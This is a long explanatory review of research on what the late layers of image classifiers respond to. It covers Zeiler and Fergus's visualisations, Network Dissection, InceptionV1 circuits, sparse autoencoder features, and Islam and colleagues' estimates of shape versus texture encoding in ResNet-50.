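# Texture and dataset correlations in the late layers of image classifiers

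## The edge-to-object account and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a label, such as "keyboard" or "Samoyed". Deep neural networks have dominated the field since 2012, when one won the ImageNet competition by a large margin. A deep network is a chain of simple computations, called layers, with numerical settings learned from labelled photographs. These photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

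Image classifiers are commonly described as responding to edges in their early layers, then to textures, then to parts of objects, and finally to whole objects. Many readers have concluded that a network recognises a cat by assembling the cat's shape, but later work found that networks often classify by texture when texture and shape indicate different classes. Whether this finding conflicts with the edge-to-object account depends on what the account claims, and it makes several claims at once.

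### How the networks work

In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined a convolutional network that is small by later standards and makes a convenient worked example. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, so 147 numbers. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

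$$y = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

The result is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The grid of results is the filter's activation map (or feature map), a record of where the pattern occurs in the image. A filter together with its map is a channel. Researchers who study late layers usually call a channel a unit, though some use that word only for a single position in the map.

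The second layer applies filters to the 96 maps from the first in the same way, so its filters can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Zeiler and Fergus's network has five of these convolutional layers, followed by two "fully connected" layers of 4,096 units each, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. The output layer then produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

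After layers 1, 2 and 5, the network also pools, keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 block of a map. Pooling shrinks the maps and makes the response less sensitive to small shifts, because a block's maximum often stays the same when a pattern moves by a pixel or two. It also discards some information about where things are.

The receptive field of a unit at one position is the part of the image that can affect it. It grows with depth because each filter covers a patch of the previous layer's maps, and each entry in that patch already depends on a patch of its own input. The filter sizes and step lengths that Zeiler and Fergus give imply a field 7 pixels across in layer 1, 75 in layer 3 and 139 in layer 5. So even in the last convolutional layer, a unit at one position can respond to less than half of the image's area, and only the fully connected layers take in the whole image.

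Training sets the network's weights, which start at uninformative values. The network processes a small batch of labelled images, and the training program computes a loss, which for classifiers is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The label is the only information used in training about what the network should have found in the image.

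Vision transformers, the main alternative, don't use sliding filters in most of their layers. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers that includes a code for its position. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each patch's list a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights computed from the patches' contents. The class scores come from an average of the final lists, or from one extra list that collects information for classification. Any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, so the receptive field does not widen gradually. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, credit this global attention for the weaker preference for texture that earlier studies report in transformers.

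In both families the "late layers" are the last convolutional or transformer stages, along with the pooled features just before the output.

### Where the account comes from

First-layer filters can be viewed directly as small images, but deeper filters can't because they act on other maps. Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards to show what activates these deeper filters. They took one strong activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and passed the result back through the layers, undoing each pooling step with a stored record of where the maximum had been and applying each filter in transposed form. This produced an image of the structure that had caused the activation. They did this for a random subset of the maps in layers 2 to 5, using each map's nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images.

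The pictures show a progression across layers. Layer 2 responds to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 is more class-specific, with maps for dog faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, Zeiler and Fergus found entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. But they also describe a layer-5 map whose nine image patches seem to have little in common. The projections show that this map responds to the grass in the background.

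They offer a second kind of evidence. They kept the trained layers fixed and trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer in turn, using a different dataset of objects, Caltech-101. Accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 76.6% with layer 4 and 86.2% with layer 5, then levelled off (85.5% with layer 7). On the larger Caltech-256, it kept rising, from 65.6% with layer 5 to 71.7% with layer 7. Later layers clearly hold information about object classes in a form that is easier to read out. The test does not show what that information consists of, since either a rich description of surfaces or a description of outlines could raise accuracy.

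The best-known wording comes from LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*. They write that the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects motifs (particular arrangements of edges), the third "may assemble" motifs into recognisable parts of objects, and the layers above it "would detect" whole objects from their parts. They later state the same hierarchy without hedging, but as a description of natural images, whose structure they say deep networks exploit. They report no experiment on what the layers of a trained network respond to. They also write that a network of 5 to 20 layers can be sensitive to details minute enough to tell a Samoyed from a white wolf, but insensitive to background, pose, lighting and surrounding objects. This describes what such a network can compute. Whether training on ImageNet produces that insensitivity has to be tested,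 and the grass map is a reason to doubt that it does.

Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the account to vision scientists and made the strongest claims about shape. He wrote that the layers gradually turn a spatial representation of the image into a "shape-based and semantic representation", and that the network acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes that go with each category. His evidence consists of pictures made with Zeiler and Fergus's method and a comparison with brains. For the comparison, he and a colleague measured how different each pair of object photographs was in a network layer's activations and in human brain responses, then checked how well the two sets of differences agreed. From the lower to the higher layers of the 2012 ImageNet winner, agreement fell with early visual cortex and rose with inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of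 the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. Monkey recordings gave similar results. LeCun and colleagues cite a related result, in which high-level network units explained half of the variance in random sets of 160 neurons from monkey inferior temporal cortex.

This is good evidence that the network and the brain group images in similar ways, but weaker evidence about which features they use to do so. Photographs of dogs share fur as well as an outline, so a system that relied on either could group them together.

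Kriegeskorte is more cautious than later citations of him suggest. He warns that the units in his illustration were chosen because they fit a bias towards interpretable units, and that they "may be the exception rather than the rule". Meaningful information could lie in combinations of many units. He also uses "shape" to mean features defined by luminance and colour, at various levels of complexity. By that definition a patch of fur could count as shape, so "shape-based" rules out much less than it appears to.

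### Three claims in one

The account, as people usually repeat it, runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

- Claim 1: on average, later layers respond to more complex things than earlier layers do.
- Claim 2: units in late layers are object detectors.
- Claim 3: the network's decision rests on an assembled representation of the object's shape.

Claim 1 has the most direct support in these sources. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because "complex" is a broad term. A basket weave is more complex than an edge, so the claim would be true even of a network whose late layers represented only elaborate textures.

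The keyboard and dog maps support Claim 2, while the grass map counts against it. The nine top images for each map, out of 50,000 validation images, show what activates a unit most strongly but little about its ordinary behaviour. Claim 2 could be false and Claim 3 true if the network spread its representation of shape over many units, as Kriegeskorte allows. The reverse could also happen if the late layers contained good object detectors but the output depended mostly on something else.

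None of the three sources tests Claim 3. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability dropped sharply and the network's answer became "tennis ball" (the picture also contained a ball). Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates the object and is "highly sensitive to local structure", rather than relying on the broad scene alone. They illustrate this with three photographs. However, sensitivity to a dog's face does not show that the network assembles parts into a whole dog, and the square hides the fur, the eyes and the outline of the head all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

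Writers seem to have moved from Claim 1 to Claim 3 mostly when restating earlier work. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) cites Kriegeskorte for the intuition that the hierarchy lets networks recognise complex shapes, and that this is how they classify correctly.

### Why a wide receptive field does not force the use of shape

A network can use an object's outline only if some unit, or some later combination of units, covers enough of the image to take in the whole outline. The BagNets that Islam and colleagues study are versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, with the receptive field capped at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so they can't classify by extended shape. A wide receptive field allows a network to use shape but doesn't guarantee that it will. A unit that could respond to 139 pixels may have weights that matter only in a small part of its field,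 or it may add up evidence for the same fur texture from across the field. Many networks finish by averaging each feature map over all positions, and the average response to fur is the same however the patches of fur are arranged.

Any feature that raises the probability of the correct label across the training images lowers the loss, whether it is a shape or a texture. If the outline of a dog and the texture of its coat predict "dog" equally well on those images, the loss has no term that favours the outline. Which one the network uses will depend on other things, such as how easily gradient descent finds each and how consistently each appears in the training images.

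The same reasoning applies beyond the object. Kriegeskorte notes that the 2012 network has units that appear selective for text and faces, although neither was among its classes. He attributes this to text and faces being statistically related to the classes the network had to detect. The same relationship could plausibly explain the grass map.

### Shape, texture, and what counts as a shortcut

Texture is repeated local pattern or surface detail whose statistics do not depend on its position in the image. Global shape is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts, while local shape is contour and structure within a small region, such as an eye or the rim of a wheel. Studies define these terms differently, which accounts for some of their disagreements. Islam and colleagues use shape to mean the two-dimensional silhouette, and note that earlier work on texture preference used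 it to mean the whole three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette. Burgert and colleagues count outlines and part-level contours as shape, and repetitive patterns and fine surface detail as texture. They would therefore classify a dog's eye as shape, whereas Islam and colleagues would not.

A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses such a correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. Islam and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would do well on any test set in which the wolves stand in snow, so ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal a shortcut.

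A feature is encoded in a layer if it can be read from the layer's activations, and it is used if changing it changes the network's output. Researchers usually test for encoding with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations, much as Zeiler and Fergus did with Caltech-101. Their grey-square experiment shows that a prominently encoded feature may not be the one the output depends on most. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest map in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Burgert and colleagues interpret the earlier literature on shape similarly, as showing that deeper layers contain shape features but classification does not consistently use them.

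These definitions are hard to apply to some ordinary objects. A single leopard spot is local shape because it has a contour, but a flank covered in spots is texture because its statistics are much the same from one stretch to another. The spots are also part of what makes the animal a leopard, so a classifier that uses them relies on texture but not on a spurious correlation. It would still mislabel a sofa with a leopard-print cover. "Shortcut" is probably the wrong word for that failure, because the classifier's rule is incomplete but uses a real property of leopards.

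A honeycomb has no characteristic outline. It can be any size and the frame can cut it off anywhere, so it is sensible for a network to recognise it by its repeating cells. The distinction between texture and shape also depends on scale, since the hexagon is global shape in a close-up where one cell fills the picture.

A fish held in a hand raises a different difficulty, because the network could be using global shape to take a shortcut. If most training photographs of some species come from anglers, fingers predict the label. This correlation is spurious because fingers are not part of a fish, and a network that depends on them will do worse on fish under water. Yet a hand has a distinctive outline and arrangement of parts, so a late unit that responded to hands would be a genuine object detector, as Claim 2 says.

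## What single units in late layers respond to

Zeiler and Fergus judged each of their maps by eye, from nine images. To find out whether late units in general are object detectors, researchers need a rule they can apply to every unit in a layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provided one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied it to more networks and reported what human raters saw in the units of each layer.

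### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images with labelled contents. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts across colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

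For each unit $k$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region above that level, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare this region with $L_c(x)$, the region that carries the label for concept $c$, by computing their intersection over union (IoU):

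$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that the two regions share, and the denominator counts those in either region. Both sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. Suppose a unit's regions cover 10,000 pixels, the "dog" regions cover 20,000, and they share 3,000. The union is then 27,000 pixels and the score is 0.11. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and its label is the highest-scoring concept.

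A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the rankings are more reliable than any absolute count.

Network Dissection tested whether it makes sense to label single units. It replaced the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner), with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures hold exactly the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct nameable concepts. This supports labeling single units, but the mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts, which suggests that some matches are easy to get.

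### Textures and objects at each layer

The most useful counts come from human raters rather than from the overlap score. The network was an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Three raters wrote a short phrase for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the phrase fitted. Units whose phrases fitted count as interpretable. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' counts and the share of the layer's interpretable units that each represents. Material and scene units make up the rest.

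| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 (63%) | 19 (33%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 (36%) | 53 (42%) | 0 | 22 (17%) |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 (18%) | 64 (26%) | 13 (5%) | 109 (44%) |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 (7%) | 72 (28%) | 17 (7%) | 127 (49%) |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 (6%) | 23 (12%) | 16 (8%) | 114 (59%) |

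The object share rises at every layer, which supports the claim that later layers respond to more complex things on average. But the mixture of textures and objects changes across layers, with no single layer where one replaces the other. Object units already outnumber texture units at conv3, yet the number of texture units peaks at conv4. That peak is partly due to conv4's width, since the texture share peaks at conv2. As a percentage of all units in a layer, interpretable or not, texture units stay between 17% and 21% from conv1 to conv4, then drop to 9% at conv5.

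The part units fit the textbook order worst. They first appear at conv3, where there are 13 of them and 109 object units. If the network built objects out of parts, one might expect a layer rich in part detectors before any object units appear. One plausible explanation is that a conv3 unit can cover only a piece of most objects, and that raters who saw 15 patches of car bodywork wrote "car". An "object unit" would then be a unit for which the patches that activate it most come from one kind of object, which is a weaker property than detecting the whole object.

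At conv5, raters accepted no description for 62 of the 256 units. Object units make up 45% of the layer, so the generalisation that units in late layers are object detectors is false for this network, even if every object label is right. The share would probably be lower in an ImageNet classifier. Zhou and colleagues found that scene training produces more detectors for high-level concepts than ImageNet training does, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

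Labelling a unit as "texture" or "object" is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Raters described one conv4 unit as detecting windows, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". It labelled another conv4 unit "crosswalk", which raters described as "horizontal lines". At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units but only 39% of those on texture units.

### How training changes the mixture

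Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve such networks, nearly all with AlexNet's design. At conv5 they had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. The one that learned to match images with ambient sound had some object and part detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires, and that recognising textures may be enough for colouring a photograph.

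Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also affects the mixture of detectors. When Zhou and colleagues trained the scene network without it, more texture detectors and fewer object detectors emerged, but accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%. Two networks with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore have different mixtures of detectors in the last convolutional layer.

Snapshots taken during training show no sign that conv5 units detect textures first and objects later. Individual units did change, and two that ended as detectors for cars and aeroplanes had earlier matched "road". When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed label in that retraining, they classified the old and new concepts as similar in shape for 47, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. Such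 similarities are a matter of judgement, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but they suggest that a unit labelled "dog" can have a fairly general sensitivity to white, shaggy surfaces.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) gives the clearest reason not to infer a network's behaviour from its unit labels. It compares standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead them. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, the adversarially trained networks chose shape about 67% of the time and the standard ones about 25%. Yet the adversarially trained networks had fewer object units and more units for textures and colours. Units with texture labels can also be highly useful for classifying by shape. The number of object units is therefore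 poor evidence for Claim 3, that the decision rests on an assembled shape.

### A car detector assembled from parts

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from reading a network's weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. A positive weight at the top of a filter's grid means that the later unit's activation rises when an earlier unit responds in the upper part of the patch.

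One unit in layer mixed4c responds to cars. It takes input from units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights are strongest for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Wheels above windows should therefore excite it less than wheels below them. The weights are direct evidence that the network uses the arrangement of parts at this step, which the images that activate the unit most could not provide.

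The same network has a more elaborate circuit for dog heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used the much cruder method of adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occurred. They also mention that some connections bypass the left and right pathways, so the later units don't depend on arrangement alone.

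These circuits show that training on ImageNet can produce units that assemble parts, but not how common such units are. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they call their evidence that the same features form in other networks "anecdotal", and it concerns low-level features like these. They didn't measure how much InceptionV1's score for a car class depends on the mixed4c unit.

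Mixed4c is also not a late layer, since four more blocks of layers follow it. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car information over several units that mainly respond to dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. They believe that this saves units, and that a later layer can still recover the right answer as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

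Finding an object detector does not rule out a large role for texture, because texture detectors can be among its inputs. Units that detect dog heads, for example, take input from fur detectors. A wheel unit could respond to a whole wheel or to the pattern of its spokes.

### Limits of labelling single units

Network Dissection can find only concepts in Broden. For example, Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect the corner of a room but get no label. A unit for something narrower than a Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap too little with "chair" to count. The method also misses any concept that several units represent jointly, such as cars in InceptionV1.

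A single label may not cover everything a unit responds to. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Zhou and colleagues show a milder case, a unit in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. It may detect aeroplanes well in most photographs, but smooth white ovals seem to be enough to activate it.

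A unit's label also depends on the 0.5% threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe two units, one for paintings and one for horses. When they loosened the threshold, the best match for both became the colour brown. Across the whole layer, looser thresholds gave more units colour and texture labels. "Horse" describes the unit's strongest responses, while "brown" is closer to what it responds to the rest of the time. Neither label is wrong, but later layers receive the weaker activations too.

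Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a fixed list of concepts. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. Olah and colleagues regard the result as causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to make the unit respond more. Top-scoring photographs don't isolate the cause in this way, since a photograph of a dog may also contain grass and a collar.

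But the method finds an extreme stimulus, which may not resemble the ones that activate the unit in ordinary photographs. The picture for the dog-head unit has geometry that no real dog could have. It helps show which features the unit responds to, but it also suggests that the unit tolerates a lot of disorder in how they are arranged. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 study, does not use the method because earlier work found its pictures harder to interpret than top-scoring images.

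### Features from sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units have led researchers to look for features instead, meaning directions in a layer's activations that each correspond to one thing. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list $z$ with only a few non-zero entries, and then rebuilds the original from it:

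$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Because only a few entries can be active for any input, each tends to specialise. Researchers label these entries much as they used to label units.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labels about 6,600 such features, 200 from each layer of three transformers: a supervised classifier; CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which was trained without human labels. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-specialists found the features easier to interpret than raw units at every layer. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts in later ones. DINOv2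 showed much the same pattern as the other two, so the conv5 layers of 2017 were probably texture-heavy because of the tasks and networks of the time rather than the lack of human labels.

This is the broadest support for the average trend, but the "object" category includes sky and ground as well as dogs and dogs' noses, so something like Zeiler and Fergus's grass map could count as an object feature. The annotators also saw class names alongside the images, which helps to identify late features but could lead someone to write "Samoyed" for a feature that responds to white fur.

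In some models the progression continues past objects to whole scenes, so late features cover an object's surroundings as well as the object. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to six of the 24 layers of a larger CLIP model and reports colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes in the deeper layers. The captions CLIP is trained on often describe scenes, so this may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

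The 2025 study also traced how earlier features contribute to later ones. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised transformer had features for green in layers 0 to 5, for round shapes in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 and dominated the decision. This looks like the textbook hierarchy, with colour contributing from the start. In the same model, a freight-car feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti.

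These diagrams show less about shape than the InceptionV1 circuits do. To keep them readable, the researchers averaged each feature over all the patches of the image, which discards the feature's position. For example, a link from "wheel" to "freight car" shows that wheels matter, but not that they have to be underneath the car.

Most of this work concerns general-purpose transformers, but Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the final stage of a convolutional network that classifies aircraft. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures or visual patterns. Sharma then suppressed selected features, and separately blurred image patches, to measure the effect on the class scores. This tests whether the network uses the features it encodes, though only for a chosen subset. Some features remained polysemantic, and their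 locations in the image were coarse.

The images that score highest on a sparse autoencoder feature can still be misleading about what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that such images explain a feature well only when the feature is confined to one place. In a transformer, attention brings in information from every patch, so a feature can be active on a patch of sky because of an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture.

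Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether features that match a human label respond to the labelled thing itself. They warn that a match can come from the background or from something that often occurs alongside the labelled thing. One concept can also split across several features, so that "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They therefore matched each label to a small group of features and made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. If the group encodes striped bellies, it should activate only when the stripes are present.

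The existing measures tested could not reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones with random weights. Among trained autoencoders for CLIP and DINOv2, those with more features matched the human labels better but tended to respond less faithfully when the labeled attribute itself changed. Some of the extra matches were presumably to other things that birds with a given attribute, such as a striped belly, have in common.

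## How much shape and texture each layer encodes

Network Dissection has no labels for shape, so counting labelled units can't show how much of a layer responds to shape rather than texture. Islam and colleagues estimated this for whole layers, without labelling units, by measuring how well each unit's response to one image predicts its response to a second image that shares only the first image's shape or only its texture.

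### Comparing responses to pairs of images

The images come from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked the pixels of each object. Islam and colleagues repainted each single-object photograph with five textures using style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface appearance of another. Two versions of the same photograph, such as a horse in a woven texture and in a bubbly one, make a shape pair. Photographs of different objects in the same texture, such as a horse and an aeroplane that both look woven, make a texture pair.

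For each unit $i$, they computed the correlation $\rho_i$ between its responses to the first and second images across many pairs. A unit that responds to the outlines of horses is active for both images of a horse and inactive for both images of an aeroplane, so its correlation across shape pairs is high. A unit that responds to weave has a high correlation across texture pairs.

The reasoning relies on mutual information, which measures how much one response reveals about the other. If a unit's responses follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the correlation sets a minimum:

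$$\mathrm{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1-\rho_i^2\right)$$

For a correlation of 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.36 and the minimum is about 0.51 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a correlation of 0.4, the minimum is only 0.09 nats.

The bound motivates the method but does not enter the final calculation. The estimator comes from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, and it simply adds up the correlations of all $N$ units in a layer. This gives one score for shape and one for texture. A third category, the residual, stands for everything else and receives the highest possible score, $N$. The softmax function then converts the three scores into numbers of units, rounded down:

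$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^{(k)}, \qquad N_k = \left\lfloor \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\, N \right\rfloor$$

### Shares by stage in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has five stages, whose outputs have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. The table gives Islam and colleagues' shape and texture shares for a network trained on ImageNet and for one trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version repainted with random textures so that texture no longer predicts the label.

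| Stage | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, stylised | Shape, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 15.3% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 33.8% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

In the ImageNet network, the texture share falls at every stage and the shape share rises, but the texture share is still about twice the shape share at the last stage. Training on stylised images barely changes these shares before stage 4, and shape overtakes texture only at stage 5.

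Islam and colleagues also measured a network trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ImageNet. Its stage 4 matches the stylised network (34.8% texture, 17.7% shape), but its stage 5 is close to the ordinary one (31.2% and 18.4%). The final round of training may have restored the texture preference mainly in the last stage, but confirming this would require measurements from before that round.

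They conclude that the network encodes most of its shape information in the last few layers. This is true of the counts, since stage 5 has 349 of the roughly 625 shape units across all five stages. But stage 5 also has nearly half of the texture units, because it is by far the widest stage. Shape's share of each stage's units rises by only 4.5 percentage points from the first stage to the last.

AlexNet follows the same trend only in its convolutional layers. Between the first convolutional layer and the pooling step after the last one, texture falls from 35.0% to 23.8% and shape rises from 17.0% to 21.7%. The trend reverses in the fully connected layers, and by fc7, the last layer before the output, texture has risen to 30.6% and shape has fallen to 18.0%.

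### How far to trust the shares

The absolute numbers mean little. For a layer of 2,048 units, the softmax formula as written would give texture its 692 units only if texture's correlations added up to about 2,047.6, which would require a nearly perfect correlation in every unit. Islam and colleagues presumably did some rescaling first, and the size of the shares depends on it. They acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline score and the normalisation.

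Texture ranks above shape under any such choice, because it had the higher total correlation at every stage of the ImageNet network. Having "twice" the share does not mean that twice as many units encode texture, and the figure of 692 does not come from a list of identified texture units. The residual has the maximum score by design, so it always receives at least a third of the layer, and its share is not a finding either.

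The shape share also has a floor well above zero. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small for the outline of most objects, has a shape share of 13.5%. The first two stages of ResNet-50 have about the same share, at 12.5% and 14.1%, so I would not treat those figures as evidence that early layers encode object shape.

Part of the reason may be that the image pairs share more than shape or texture alone. Islam and colleagues define shape as the silhouette, but two repainted versions of one photograph also share contours inside the object, the layout of the background and some of the pattern of light and dark. A unit that detects a vertical edge could respond similarly to both versions without encoding the silhouette. Texture pairs probably also share colours, since style transfer tends to carry over the palette.

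The stage 1 shares are identical across all three training sets, with 8 shape units and 27 texture units in each network. Stage 1 has only 64 channels and the method rounds to whole units, so the shares move in steps of 1.6 points and a small effect of training data would not show up. Stage 3 is more informative because its 512 channels allow steps of 0.2 points, and the networks differ by only one shape unit there. The claim that stylised training mainly affects the last two stages therefore holds up reasonably well, at least for differences this estimator can detect.

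Converting correlation to information is also a problem. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, show that the lower bound for a given correlation depends on how each variable is distributed. If those distributions are unknown, the mutual information can be arbitrarily small for any correlation. Units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so their responses are not Gaussian. Suppose a unit outputs zero for both images in 999 of 1,000 pairs and responds at full strength to both images in the remaining pair. Its correlation is 1, so the Gaussian formula gives infinite mutual information, but the true value is about 0.008 nats.

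Islam and colleagues reply that such biases cancel out when one compares shape with texture. That seems fair within a layer, because both calculations use the same units and images. It is less convincing across layers if late units are inactive more often than early ones. It is safest to treat the shares as summaries of correlations, and the number of units "encoding" something as a loose description.

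The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the final representation of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. An appendix lists 14.1% shape and 40.2% texture, but these are the stage-two values and were probably copied by mistake.

### Recovering the silhouette from a layer

Islam and colleagues also tested for shape more directly. They froze the network and trained a small convolutional module, called a read-out, to recover the object's silhouette from one stage's activations. They trained a second read-out to label each pixel with the object's class as well. The score is the average IoU between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage.

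With a single-layer read-out on ResNet-50, the silhouette score rose from 44.7 at stage 1 to 59.6 at stage 3 and 70.8 at stage 4, then stayed level at stage 5 (70.6). The class score rose from 10.9 at stage 3 to 33.9 at stage 4 and 50.9 at stage 5. The last stage therefore adds information about what the object is, but no further information about its outline that this read-out can use. An untrained network scores 48.0 for silhouettes at its last stage, which suggests that the trained network's stage 1 score is weak evidence of learned shape.

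Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the silhouette score to 77.3. Islam and colleagues infer that early layers hold some shape information that late layers lose. But earlier feature maps also have higher resolution, which would help produce a sharper mask whatever features they encode.

A three-layer read-out on the last stage scored 79.8, close to the 82.2 that the same design scored when the whole network was trained for the task. Most of this ability appeared early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through the training images, read-outs reached 97% of their final silhouette score and 88% of their final class score.

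These scores are high for a network that never trained on outlines, but they do not show that its outlines are independent of texture. The read-outs were trained on ordinary photographs, in which an object usually differs from its background in surface and colour. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet network's silhouette score fell to 45.7 and its class score to 8.5. The network trained on stylised images did better, with 60.3 and 26.4. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because painting the same texture over the object and the background makes the boundary harder to find.

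Islam and colleagues checked whether the units with the highest shape or texture correlations mattered most to the read-outs. They set the top 300 units of one kind to zero in the last stage of the ImageNet network, without retraining. The class score fell from 50.9 to 38.0 without the shape units and to 37.6 without the texture units. It fell almost as far, to 40.0, without 300 residual units. The silhouette score was slightly lower without the shape units (61.6) than without the texture units (66.3), but it was 62.9 without the residual units. In this network, the units with the highest correlations seem only slightly more important than the rest.

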